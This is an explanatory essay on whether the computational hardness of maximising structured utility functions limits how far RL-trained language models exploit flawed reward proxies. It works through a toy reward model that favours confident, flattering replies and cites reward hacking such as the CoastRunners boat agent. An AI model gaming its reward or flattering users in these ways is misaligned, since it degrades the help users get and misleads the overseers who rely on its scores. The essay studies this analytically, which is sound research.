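# Does the worst-case intractability of maximising a utility function matter for learned AI optimisers?

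## The question and the ideas it rests on

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists and decision theorists use these functions to describe what a person or machine prefers. Engineers also write them down, or train models to compute them, and then search for outcomes that score highly. For many of these functions, including some that fit on a single page, finding the best outcome is NP-hard. The term comes from computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computers need to solve problems. It means roughly that no known method finds the best outcome in reasonable time in every case.

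Training adjusts language models and other AI systems until their outputs tend to score well. These systems do not search for the best possible output, and a better one may exist. A theorem about how much computation it takes to find the best outcome therefore does not obviously apply to them. People disagree about whether the theorem constrains these systems anyway, and above all about whether it limits the damage when the function they optimise is wrong.

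### Features and interaction terms

Suppose that n yes/no properties, or features, describe an outcome. There are then 2ⁿ possible outcomes, and a utility function without any structure would need a separate number for each. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, examine functions that break up into a sum of smaller ones:

u = f₁(Z₁) + f₂(Z₂) + … + fₖ(Zₖ)

Each Z is a small set of features, and the sets may overlap. A utility function of this form is called a structured utility. A term that depends on only one feature adds the same amount regardless of the other features. An interaction term depends on two or more features jointly, so one feature changes how much another adds to the utility.

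Bacchus and Grove illustrate this with health and wealth. Their imaginary agent assigns a utility of 5 to having both, 2 to health alone, 1 to wealth alone and 0 to neither. Health and wealth alone account for only 3 of the 5, so an interaction term supplies the other 2. The term also affects which gambles the agent prefers. If two separate coin tosses decide health and wealth, the expected utility is 2. If a single toss decides both together, the expected utility is 2.5, although the chance of each is still one half. An agent without the interaction term would not care which gamble it got.

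*Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (Robu and Klein, 2025) uses the same kind of function for negotiations over many yes/no issues, with a weight for each issue, each pair of issues, and so on for larger groups. Such functions stay compact even when the number of outcomes is enormous. With 300 issues and no interactions beyond pairs, the function needs only 300 single weights and at most 44,850 pair weights.

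A small example will serve throughout. A language model answers a user's question, and four features describe the reply:

- a: it cites sources
- b: its tone is confident
- c: it flatters the user
- d: it flags what is uncertain

Each letter equals 1 if the reply has the feature and 0 if it does not. Suppose that the real worth of the reply to the user is

true utility = 3a + 2b + c + 3d − 2bd − 5bc

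The first four terms each give a value to one feature, including 1 for flattery because it is pleasant. The other two are interaction terms. One subtracts 2 when a reply has a confident tone and also admits uncertainty, because the two conflict. The other subtracts 5 when a reply combines confidence with flattery, since a user who hears both may stop checking the answer. Flattery therefore adds 1 to the score of a reply without a confident tone and subtracts 4 from the score of a confident one.

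### True utility, proxies and Goodhart's law

The example stipulates the true utility, but in practice nobody has such a formula. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, points out that even someone who had settled on 24 criteria for a decision would have to score each option on every criterion and set the criteria's relative weights, and that the criteria might not simply add up. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, add that a single person rarely has a coherent utility function. "True utility" is best read as shorthand for what people want from a system, even if they can state it only imperfectly.

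Developers therefore optimise a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for the true function. For language models, the proxy is often a reward model, a second model trained on human comparisons to predict which of two replies people prefer. It can also be an automatic check, such as a set of tests that a program must pass. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define the "proxy gap" as an output's true value minus its proxy value.

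Now let the proxy in the example be right about everything except one term:

proxy = 3a + 2b + c + 3d − 2bd + 2bc

The bc term is misspecified, meaning that its size or sign differs from the true one. Such an error could arise by accident if raters like confident replies and friendly ones but seldom see a reply that is strongly both, because the reward model then gets little evidence that the combination is harmful. The proxy gap is −7 for every reply that combines confidence with flattery, and zero for all others.

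| Features present | True utility | Proxy | |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, d | 6 | 6 | |
| a, b, d | 6 | 6 | |
| a, c, d | 7 | 7 | true optimum |
| a, b, c | 1 | 8 | |
| a, b, c, d | 2 | 9 | proxy optimum |

This proxy is wrong only for replies that contain both b and c. These make up 4 of the 16 possible replies, so a test on replies picked at random would show the proxy to be exactly right three times out of four. But two of the 4 replies it gets wrong have the two highest proxy scores. The reply with all four features scores 9 on the proxy but is worth 2 to the user, while the best reply is worth 7.

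This is a small example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law comes from a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated it, Marilyn Strathern popularised it, and researchers have only recently tried to express it mathematically.

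The law covers several mechanisms. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four, following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant:

- In the regressional kind, the proxy and the goal are only imperfectly correlated. A basketball team that drafts players on height alone gets tall players, and some of them play badly.
- In the extremal kind, optimisation moves outcomes out of the range in which the correlation held.
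- In the causal kind, proxy and goal share a cause, and pushing on the proxy leaves the goal where it was. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an illustration: if informative answers happen to be longer, a reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting on its scores then yields longer answers that are no better.
- In the adversarial kind, the system under optimisation actively manipulates the proxy.

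The four-feature reply comes closest to the extremal kind, if one assumes that confident flattery was rare among the replies the raters saw.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. A measure with small errors everywhere may be safer to optimise than one that is nearly always right but occasionally very wrong.

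Proxy exploitation is gaining proxy score through the proxy's errors rather than through true utility. In machine learning it is usually called reward hacking. Maier and colleagues cite the well-known case of an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent earned points at checkpoints, and it learned to circle endlessly collecting points without finishing the race.

### What NP-hardness means

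A computer can find both optima in the table by scoring all 16 replies. This method, called enumeration, soon becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Robu and Klein put the number of combinations at about 10¹⁵ for 50 features and about 10³⁰ for 100. At a billion evaluations a second, enumeration would take 13 days for 50 features and about 40 trillion years for 100. With 300 features there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, too many for any computer ever to check.

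A large number of combinations does not by itself make a problem hard. If the 300 features had no interaction terms, finding the best outcome would take 300 simple decisions, including each feature whose weight is positive and leaving out the rest. Interaction terms remove this shortcut, because the right choice for one feature then depends on the choices for others. Some patterns of interaction are still manageable. In an example from Robu and Klein, 100 issues fall into five groups of 20 that connect only through six shared issues, and about 335 million evaluations are enough. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) describes a result by Camara (2022) showing that separable structure can also make choice tractable. Without such structure, hardness proofs apply even to utilities whose interaction terms are all pairwise.

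The proofs rely on a distinction between finding an answer and checking one. If someone claims to have an outcome that scores at least 500, anyone can check by putting it into the function. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for all of them. Standard examples are planning the shortest round trip through a list of cities and packing the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit. Nearly all specialists believe that no fast methods for these problems exist, though nobody has proved it. Mathematicians write this belief as P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial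 time.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, the time needed to solve the hardest instance of a given size. The average case, the time needed on instances drawn from a stated distribution, can be very different. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post sceptical of using complexity theory to bound AI, describes that theory's results as mainly facts about deterministic and fully general solutions. A method can solve most instances, or return a good answer rather than the best one, without contradicting an NP-hardness proof.

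### Learned optimisers

An optimiser is any procedure that searches for high-scoring outcomes, and enumeration is the crudest. A learned optimiser is a trained model whose outputs score well on an objective but are not guaranteed to be the best. Language models trained by reinforcement learning are the main case here. During this training, the model produces replies, the proxy scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

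Such a model always falls short of its objective, and Maier and colleagues divide the shortfall into three parts. Approximation error arises because a network of limited size cannot represent the ideal behaviour exactly. Estimation error arises because the training data are a finite sample of the situations the model will meet. Optimisation error arises because training stops before it reaches the best possible weights. In practice all three are above zero, so a trained model almost certainly does not maximise the objective, even if the objective itself was right.

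Training is itself a hard problem in theory. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) recounts Blum and Rivest's 1992 result that deciding whether a network with only two hidden units and one output unit can classify a given set of examples correctly is NP-complete, meaning that it is both NP-hard and in NP. Engineers nevertheless train networks with billions of weights, which is consistent with the theorem because it concerns fitting the examples perfectly in the worst case.

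### Two views of what hardness implies

One view is that intractability naturally limits extreme optimisation. Heylighen calculates that a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible forms, and concludes that no physical computer could systematically search these for the one with the highest utility. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, proposes computational hardness as a firmer basis than "intelligence" for judging what AI can do, and describes using hard problems to build boxes that no intelligence can escape.

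On the opposing view, approximate search is enough to find and exploit wrongly specified interaction terms, because an optimiser only needs to find an outcome that the proxy overrates, not the best outcome. Wang and colleagues argue that training pushes models to exploit what a proxy fails to measure because this takes less computation than earning high scores through real improvement.

### Three separate questions

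Arguments on this subject often run together three questions that have different answers.

NP-hardness bears directly on whether an optimiser can find the optimum. With four binary features, it can do so by evaluating all 16 combinations. With 300 features and unrestricted interactions, no known practical method is guaranteed to find the optimum for every function.

**Can an optimiser find a high score?** It may be able to, even when the exact optimum is provably hard to find. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that the limits of practical computation apply to advanced AI too, but notes that these limits are often worst-case bounds and that approximate solutions often perform well with far less computation. One example is the problem of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. According to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay against using complexity theory to dismiss AI risk,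 by 2007 there was a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world within 0.0474% of the optimal length. Problems differ a good deal in how easily they can be approximated, so success with city tours does not carry over to every utility function.

**Is an outcome with a high score good?** That depends on how the proxy relates to true utility, not on how hard the search is. In the example, an optimiser that misses the proxy's maximum of 9 might stop at the reply with a, c and d, which scores 7 and has the highest true utility of any reply. It might equally stop at the reply with a, b and c, which scores 8 but has a true utility of only 1, lower than that of the proxy optimum.

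A further question is how much optimisation it takes to cause harm. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) separates this question from claims about extreme optimisation. One can believe that almost any goal leads to disaster when a system pursues it without limit, and still not know whether a realistic amount of optimisation is anywhere near enough to cause one.

Perfect optimisation of a flawed proxy does not have to end badly either. If the proxy had given the combination of confidence and flattery −4 instead of +2, the term would still have been misspecified, but the reply with a, c and d would have scored highest on the proxy. An optimiser that found the exact maximum would then have given the user the best possible answer.

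## What the hardness proofs say about utilities with interaction terms

### Writing down a utility with interactions

Decision theory has an older name for structured utilities, generalised additive independence (GAI) models. Peter Fishburn proposed them in 1967, and *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) restates the theorem behind them. In a GAI model, the features are sorted into groups, which may overlap, and the utility is a sum of terms, one for each group. Fishburn proved that a person's utility has this form exactly when the person is indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probabilities to every combination of features within each group, even if the correlations across groups differ. The imaginary agent who valued health and wealth together cared how the two were correlated, so a GAI model has to put them in the same group.

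The individual terms are not unique. Braziunas and Boutilier take the utility u₁(x₁, x₂) + u₂(x₂, x₃). Adding a function of x₂ to u₁ and subtracting it from u₂ doesn't change any outcome's utility. In their example, this swaps a term's ratings of two combinations, from 10 and 5 to 5 and 10. So it makes no sense to call one term of a proxy misspecified until there is a fixed way of writing the function. For yes/no features, one such way is a polynomial with a weight for each feature, each pair of features, and so on. Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models*, note that an expansion of this kind is unique.

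Robu and Klein call a utility k-additive if no product in its polynomial involves more than k features. A utility without interactions is 1-additive, and the utility of the four-feature reply is 2-additive. With n yes/no features, a 2-additive utility has at most n + n(n − 1)/2 weights. For 100 features, that is 5,050 weights, or 166,750 if triples are allowed.

A utility function needs some structure before anyone can even communicate it. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, consider two people whose utilities can take any form, as long as more of each objective is never worse. They prove that any procedure that reliably finds the outcome with the highest combined utility must, in the worst case, exchange a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. Because this limit is on communication, it would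 hold even if P = NP. A 2-additive utility avoids it, because a few thousand numbers describe the whole function, but finding the best outcome from those numbers may still be hard.

### A proof from independent sets

A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are joined in pairs by edges. An independent set is a group of nodes with no edge between any two of them. Finding the largest independent set in a graph is a classic NP-hard problem. To prove that maximising a 2-additive utility function is also NP-hard, it is enough to translate any graph into such a function whose best outcome is a largest independent set. A fast method for maximising these functions would then also find largest independent sets quickly.

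The translation gives each node i a feature xᵢ, which equals 1 if the outcome includes the node and 0 if it does not. The utility is

u(x) = (sum of all xᵢ) − 2 × (sum of xᵢxⱼ over all edges i–j)

Each chosen node adds 1 to the utility, and each edge with both ends chosen subtracts 2. An example graph has five nodes and the edges 1–2, 2–3, 2–4, 3–4 and 4–5. Nodes 2, 3 and 4 form a triangle, node 1 is joined to node 2, and node 5 is joined to node 4.

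| Nodes chosen | Edges with both ends chosen | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | −5 |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 0 | 3 |

The largest independent set consists of nodes 1, 3 and 5, and it is also the outcome with the highest utility. The proof that the two always coincide takes four steps:

1. An independent set with s nodes incurs no penalties, so its utility is s. The highest utility is therefore at least the size of the largest independent set.
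2. Now take any outcome that includes both ends of some edge, and drop one of the two nodes. This loses 1 and removes at least one penalty of 2, so the utility rises by at least 1.
3. Repeat until no such edge remains. What is left is an independent set, whose utility equals its size. Since the utility only rose along the way, an outcome with utility v always leads to an independent set of size at least v.
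4. The highest utility therefore cannot exceed the size of the largest independent set, so the two are equal.

Starting from all five nodes, dropping node 2 raises the utility from −5 to 0, and dropping node 4 raises it to 3.

The proof uses only terms with at most two features and weights of 1 and −2, so the problem is hard even without large groups or large numbers. It also remains hard when each feature has few interactions. *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) mentions a result about vertex covers, which are sets of nodes that touch every edge. Even if no node has more than three edges, a fast method that always came within a factor slightly below 145/144 of the smallest cover would prove P = NP. The nodes outside a vertex cover form an independent set, so finding the smallest cover also finds the largest independent set. Maximising a utility exactly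 is therefore NP-hard even when each feature interacts with at most three others. With at most two, the interactions form only chains and rings, and the problem is easy.

### Why settling for less does not always help

For the independent-set utility, it is NP-hard even to find an outcome guaranteed to be worth half as much as the best one, or a tenth. David Zuckerman proved in 2006 that it is NP-hard to approximate the largest independent set within a factor of n^(1−ε), for any ε above zero. With a million nodes and ε = 0.1, that factor is about 250,000. Steps 2 and 3 of the proof extend this result to utilities, because a method that guaranteed some share of the highest utility would also yield an independent set with at least that share of the largest size. Choosing a single node guarantees a share of 1/n, and unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee much more than that on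 every graph.

Results of this kind rest on the PCP theorem, proved in the early 1990s. An ordinary NP-hardness proof may only show that it is hard to tell a best score of 500 from a best score of 499, which an approximate method doesn't need to do. The PCP theorem creates a large gap between the two scores. PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proof", a format in which a checker reads only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. The checker always accepts a correct proof of a true claim, and it rejects any supposed proof of a false claim at least half the time.

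The proof turns this into a graph with a node for every combination of a random choice and a set of bits that would lead the checker to accept. An edge joins two nodes if they share a random choice or disagree about a bit. An independent set corresponds to one consistent proof and a set of checks it passes. If the claim is true, some independent set covers all the checks, and if it is false, none covers more than half. Anyone who could reliably approximate the largest independent set to within less than a factor of two could therefore decide whether the claim is true. Repeating the checks widens the gap, and later refinements brought it to n^(1−ε).

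Zuckerman's result relies on graphs in which some nodes have many edges. If no feature conflicts with more than three others, an optimiser can choose a feature, discard those it conflicts with, and repeat. This keeps at least a quarter of all the features, and so achieves at least a quarter of the maximum utility.

An approximation ratio also depends on where zero is on the utility scale. Braziunas and Boutilier point out that preferences determine a utility function except for its zero point and unit. In the five-node example, choosing nodes 2 and 5 gives a utility of 2 out of a possible 3, or 67%. Adding 100 to the utility of every outcome changes no preference, but the same choice then gives 102 out of 103, or 99%. The ratios in these theorems are informative only if zero means something, such as the value of doing nothing.

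### Utilities that are easy to maximise

Deciding feature by feature maximises any utility without interaction terms, provided that every combination of features is possible. A budget rules out some combinations, which can turn the task into an NP-hard packing problem even without interaction terms.

Interaction terms do not by themselves make a utility hard to maximise. Grabisch and Labreuche give the example of evaluating students on their marks in mathematics, physics and languages. The evaluators care more about physics than languages if a student is weak in mathematics, and more about languages than physics if the student is strong in mathematics. The subjects interact, but a higher mark in any of them is always better, so the best student has top marks in everything. Decision theorists call this weak independence, which means that a person's ranking of the levels of one feature never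 depends on the levels of the others. Grabisch and Labreuche assert that it holds in most decision problems. If they are right, most utilities are easy to maximise as long as every combination of levels is available.

Grabisch and Labreuche report a reduction from exponential to quadratic complexity for 2-additive models. The reduction applies to fitting a model to a person's judgements, not to finding the best outcome, which was already easy. The fitted utility must never fall when a feature improves, and for 20 features with five levels each this imposes about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ constraints. Grabisch and Labreuche prove that such a utility always splits into non-negative terms that each satisfy the condition separately. Checking those terms takes only 7,680 constraints, though the model still has 4,850 parameters.

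*UCP-Networks* (Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman, 2013) allows the preferred value of one feature to depend on others, as long as these dependencies never form a cycle. A UCP-network, or UCP-net, is a diagram with arrows from "parent" features to "child" features, and each term of the utility scores one feature given its parents. Improving a parent must raise its own term by at least as much as it could lower its children's terms combined. An optimiser can then find the best outcome by going through the features in the order of the arrows and setting each to its best value given its parents. This takes time proportional to the size of the network. It works because, starting from any outcome, none of these changes lowers the utility, and every starting point leads to the same final outcome.

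No UCP-net can represent the true utility of the four-feature reply, because flattery and confidence would each have to be a parent of the other. Flattery helps only if the tone is not confident, and in a reply that does not flag uncertainty, confidence helps only if there is no flattery. A UCP-net can represent the proxy, which has the wrong sign on the term for confidence and flattery. Under the proxy, citing sources, flattering and flagging uncertainty always raise the score, and confidence never lowers it. A sweep that settles confidence last includes all four features and reaches the proxy's maximum of 9. Here the error makes the proxy structurally simpler than the true utility, but an error can also make a proxy more complex, for instance by adding a conflict that the true utility does not contain.

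**Complements.** Two features are complements if their interaction term is positive and substitutes if it is negative. If all the interactions are pairwise and all are complements, a computer can find the best outcome exactly by solving a minimum-cut problem. For yes/no features, a term with positive weight w can be rewritten as

w·xᵢxⱼ = (w/2)·xᵢ + (w/2)·xⱼ − (w/2)·[xᵢ ≠ xⱼ]

where the bracket equals 1 if exactly one of the two features is present. A complement is thus equivalent to a bonus for each feature and a fine for separating them. After adding up the bonuses, each feature has a net weight.

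The best outcome can be found by dividing a network of pipes that has a source and a sink. A pipe runs from the source to each feature with a positive net weight, and from each feature with a negative net weight to the sink. Each of these pipes has a capacity equal to the size of the feature's net weight. A pipe of capacity w/2 joins each pair of complements. Any division of the network into a source side and a sink side represents the outcome that includes the features on the source side. The total capacity of the pipes that cross the division is the sum of the positive net weights left out, the sizes of the negative net weights included, and w/2 for each pair of complements that the division separates. That total equals a constant minus the utility, so the division with the smallest total gives the best outcome. Algorithms that find such a division in polynomial time have existed since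 the 1970s.

A minimum cut can find the best set of features even when the gains come only from combinations. Suppose two features each lower the score by 1, but having both also adds 3. A search that adds one feature at a time, and only if the score rises, will add neither. The minimum cut includes both, which raises the score by 1.

Relabelling extends the method to some substitutes. In the reply example, confidence conflicts with flagging uncertainty. If d′ = 1 − d stands for *not* flagging it, then −2bd becomes −2b + 2bd′, which turns the conflict into a complement. Relabelling can remove every conflict unless some ring of interactions contains an odd number of conflicts. The triangle in the five-node graph has three, so relabelling can't remove them all. Relabelling node 2 turns two of them into complements, but nodes 3 and 4 still conflict.

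**Sparse interactions.** A third approach is to eliminate features one by one, a form of dynamic programming. In the five-node graph, node 1 interacts only with node 2. If node 2 is absent, including node 1 adds 1, and if node 2 is present, it is best to leave node 1 out. The term 1 − x₂ can therefore replace node 1 altogether, and 1 − x₄ can replace node 5 in the same way. What remains is

2 + x₃ − 2(x₂x₃ + x₂x₄ + x₃x₄)

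which reaches its maximum of 3 when node 3 is present and nodes 2 and 4 are absent.

The number of evaluations depends on how many other features each feature still interacts with when the method eliminates it. The treewidth w of the interaction graph is the largest such number under the best possible order of elimination, and the method takes roughly n × 2^(w+1) evaluations. A chain of features has treewidth 1. A square grid of 17 by 17 features has treewidth 17, so its 289 features need about 76 million evaluations, which a laptop can manage. If 300 features all interact with one another, the treewidth is 299 and the method is no faster than trying every combination. Boutilier and colleagues add that the number of evaluations depends on finding a good order, and finding the best one is itself NP-hard.

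Robu and Klein use a related shortcut for clustered issues. They try every setting of the shared issues and, for each one, search the clusters separately. Splitting the graph further makes the clusters smaller but usually adds shared issues, so further splits eventually stop reducing the total search.

There is little evidence on how often people's preferences fall into these easy classes. Zilberstein and colleagues asked each participant to make around 40 comparisons about heart transplant policy, and fitted a utility with no interaction terms. Predictors based on language models were no more accurate, even though they could also use the participants' written explanations. Robu and Klein, by contrast, point to supply chains and power grids, where the value of one item depends strongly on the others. An additive utility may also fit people's answers well because the questions involve only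 a few broad objectives.

### Guarantees for the hard cases

Maximising a utility whose only interactions are between pairs of substitutes is NP-hard in general, because the independent-set utility is of this kind. Such utilities are submodular, meaning that a feature adds less the more other features are already present. If a submodular utility is never negative, a randomised method still guarantees half of the maximum on average. If extra features never hurt, only a limited number are allowed, and an outcome with no features is worth zero, then repeatedly adding the feature with the largest gain guarantees about 63% of the maximum. Neither guarantee covers the independent-set utility, which can be negative (it is −5 when all five nodes are chosen) and can fall when nodes are added.

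The Max-Cut problem, which is to divide the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them, shows how much these conditions matter. Each edge contributes xᵢ + xⱼ − 2xᵢxⱼ, which equals 1 if its ends are in different groups and 0 otherwise. The total has the same interaction terms as the independent-set utility, −2 for every edge. Only the weights of the single features differ, because each node counts once for every edge it has. Yet the best known approximation guarantee rises from little more than 1/n to about 88%.

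| Utility | Best known guarantee | Guaranteeing more than this is NP-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Independent set | little more than 1/n | 1/n^(1−ε) |
| Max-Cut | 0.878 | 16/17, or about 0.941 |
| Max-3SAT | 7/8 | 7/8 |

Michel Goemans and David Williamson found the Max-Cut method in 1995. It replaces each yes/no choice with a direction in high-dimensional space, which turns the task into one computers can solve efficiently. It then divides the space with a random plane and puts the nodes on one side in one group and the rest in the other.

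In Max-3SAT, each term depends on three features and adds 1 to the utility unless they take one forbidden combination out of eight. Setting every feature by a coin toss therefore satisfies 7/8 of the terms on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing any larger share is NP-hard, even when some outcome satisfies every term. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee noticeably better results than random guessing in the worst case.

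For Max-Cut, a gap remains between 0.878 and 0.941. According to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), beating 0.878 is as hard as refuting the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game is a pairwise utility. Each node of a graph takes one of k colours, and each edge has a rule that pairs every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. An edge adds 1 to the utility if its two ends obey the rule. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find, because the colour of one node determines the colours of all the nodes connected to it, and there are only k colours to try.

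Khot's conjecture concerns games in which a few rules must be broken. It states that, for any small ε and enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some colouring obeys a share 1 − ε of the rules from games in which no colouring obeys more than a share ε. No conjecture is needed for looser rules, which let several colours at one end go with the same colour at the other. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) describes how the PCP theorem and a theorem about repeated checks together make it NP-hard to distinguish fully solvable games from games in which only a tiny share of the rules can be obeyed.

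The Unique Games Conjecture may now have been proved. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that rumours of a proof by OpenAI reached specialists in September 2026. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of the mathematics that OpenAI released in October, lists a proof of the full statement, including a version in 475 files of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Specialists do not yet all treat the statement as proved. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026), also from October, still assumes it as a conjecture, while Fortnow and Gasarch jokingly corrected "conjecture" to "theorem" in November.

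There is some reason for caution about the Unique Games proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen compared another OpenAI proof, on the Navier–Stokes equations, with its Lean version and found that the two did not match, though Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve that problem. If the Unique Games proof holds up, 0.878 is the limit for Max-Cut unless P = NP. According to *Mathematics of Data Science*, the Goemans–Williamson approach would then give the best possible ratios for a large class of problems.

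### What the theorems leave open

These results all describe how the computation needed for the hardest instances grows with the number of features. They do not set a minimum for a utility with 300 features, or for any other fixed size. For any particular utility function, there is a short program that prints the best outcome, although nobody may know which program it is. The theorems rule out a fast method that works for every function in the class, but an optimiser trained on one reward model does not need to work for every function.

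NP-hardness alone does not imply that running time grows exponentially. Researchers usually derive that from a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which solving 3SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI announced a disproof of the hypothesis on 26 October 2026. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the proof is an algorithm that runs in subexponential time, and a group led by Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams is due to check it. Such an algorithm would not show that P = NP, but the practical difference could be large. For example, the function 2^√n eventually outgrows every polynomial, yet at n = 300 it is only about 164,000, compared with 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 2ⁿ. This function is only one example of subexponential growth, not the running time of OpenAI's algorithm.

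The proofs also don't establish how hard typical instances are. PCP constructions produce graphs that encode logical puzzles, and the proofs don't imply that a reward model's interactions resemble those graphs. Random instances are covered by a separate theory, with different thresholds.

The four-feature reply showed that a high proxy score can go with a low true utility, and this remains possible with an approximation guarantee. Suppose the five-node utility is a proxy that omits a conflict between nodes 1 and 5, and that this conflict subtracts 10 from the true utility. Choosing nodes 2 and 5 scores 2 on the proxy and has a true utility of 2. Choosing nodes 1 and 5 gives the same proxy score but a true utility of −8. A method that guarantees two thirds of the proxy's maximum could return either pair. Hardness holds back beneficial optimisation as well as harmful optimisation, because the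 corrected function, which includes the missing conflict, belongs to the same NP-hard class.

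## How a policy-trained language model optimises

A language model trained by reinforcement learning receives scores for its replies only during training. Afterwards it answers new prompts without seeing any scores.

### Searching afresh and learning in advance

Direct optimisation searches for a good output each time a new input arrives, as a chess program does when it works through possible moves before each turn. Amortised optimisation trains a function beforehand to map inputs to good outputs. Training takes a lot of computation, but each later input needs only one run of the function, so the initial computation is spread over many uses. Amos (2022) writes in *Tutorial on amortized optimization* that this can be many orders of magnitude faster than conventional optimisation when similar problems keep recurring.

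A forum post from the AI company Conjecture, *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, applies the distinction to AI safety. A direct optimiser with enough computing time can find solutions unlike anything it produced before. An amortised optimiser can only generalise from its training, so according to the post, its behaviour should stay closer to what developers have already seen. This argument is strongest if the training data consist of solved examples, which developers could inspect.

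Amortised optimisation does not need solved examples, however. *Meta Optimal Transport* (2022) describes training that minimises

average over inputs x of J(z(x); x)

where z(x) is the model's output for input x and J is the cost of that output. Training of this kind only has to evaluate what the model itself produces. Reinforcement learning works in the same way, so a language model can learn high-scoring replies that no person ever demonstrated. One commenter on the Conjecture post pointed out that if training happens to visit the unwanted solutions a direct optimiser would find, the amortised model will learn to produce them too.

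### One training step

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of the whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Researchers call this distribution over replies the policy, written π.

Policy-gradient training adjusts the model's weights to raise the average reward, using only the scores of sampled replies. One widely used version is GRPO, which Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out. A single step goes as follows:

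1. The model writes a group of replies y₁, y₂, … to the same prompt x.
2. The proxy gives each reply a score rᵢ.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each rᵢ and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the reply's advantage, Aᵢ.
4. The algorithm moves the weights a small distance in the direction given by the sum of Aᵢ × ∇log π(yᵢ | x). Here ∇log π(yᵢ | x) is the change in the weights that most increases the log-probability of reply yᵢ.

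Replies with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the model from the four-feature example writes four replies, and the flawed proxy gives them a mean score of 6.75.

| Features present | Proxy score | Advantage | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, d | 6 | −0.90 | 6 |
| a, b, d | 6 | −0.90 | 6 |
| a, c, d | 7 | +0.30 | 7 |
| a, b, c | 8 | +1.51 | 1 |

The step pushes hardest towards the confident, flattering reply, which is worth the least to the user. The reply with all four features, which would score highest on the proxy, was not in the group. That reply may still become more likely, because every reply depends on the same weights, and a change that favours confident flattery in one reply tends to favour it in others.

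The compute each step needs depends on the number and length of the samples, not on how many replies are possible, because no part of the step searches for the best reply. An older algorithm, PPO, also keeps each step small. It removes the incentive to change a token's probability any further once the ratio of new to old probability leaves a narrow range around 1, as Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

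If all the replies in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Cai and colleagues identify this as a problem for hard tasks with pass/fail rewards. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 replies has only about a 1.6% chance of containing a success.

### The distribution that training aims for

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, π_ref, which is the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty uses the KL divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over replies y that the new policy produces. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Training then tries to maximise

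average reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This objective has an exact solution. Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible replies, and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log Z + β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)). After substituting this for the reward, the π_ref terms cancel, and the objective becomes

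β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first part does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second part is never negative and is zero only if π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, which gives each reply a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β).

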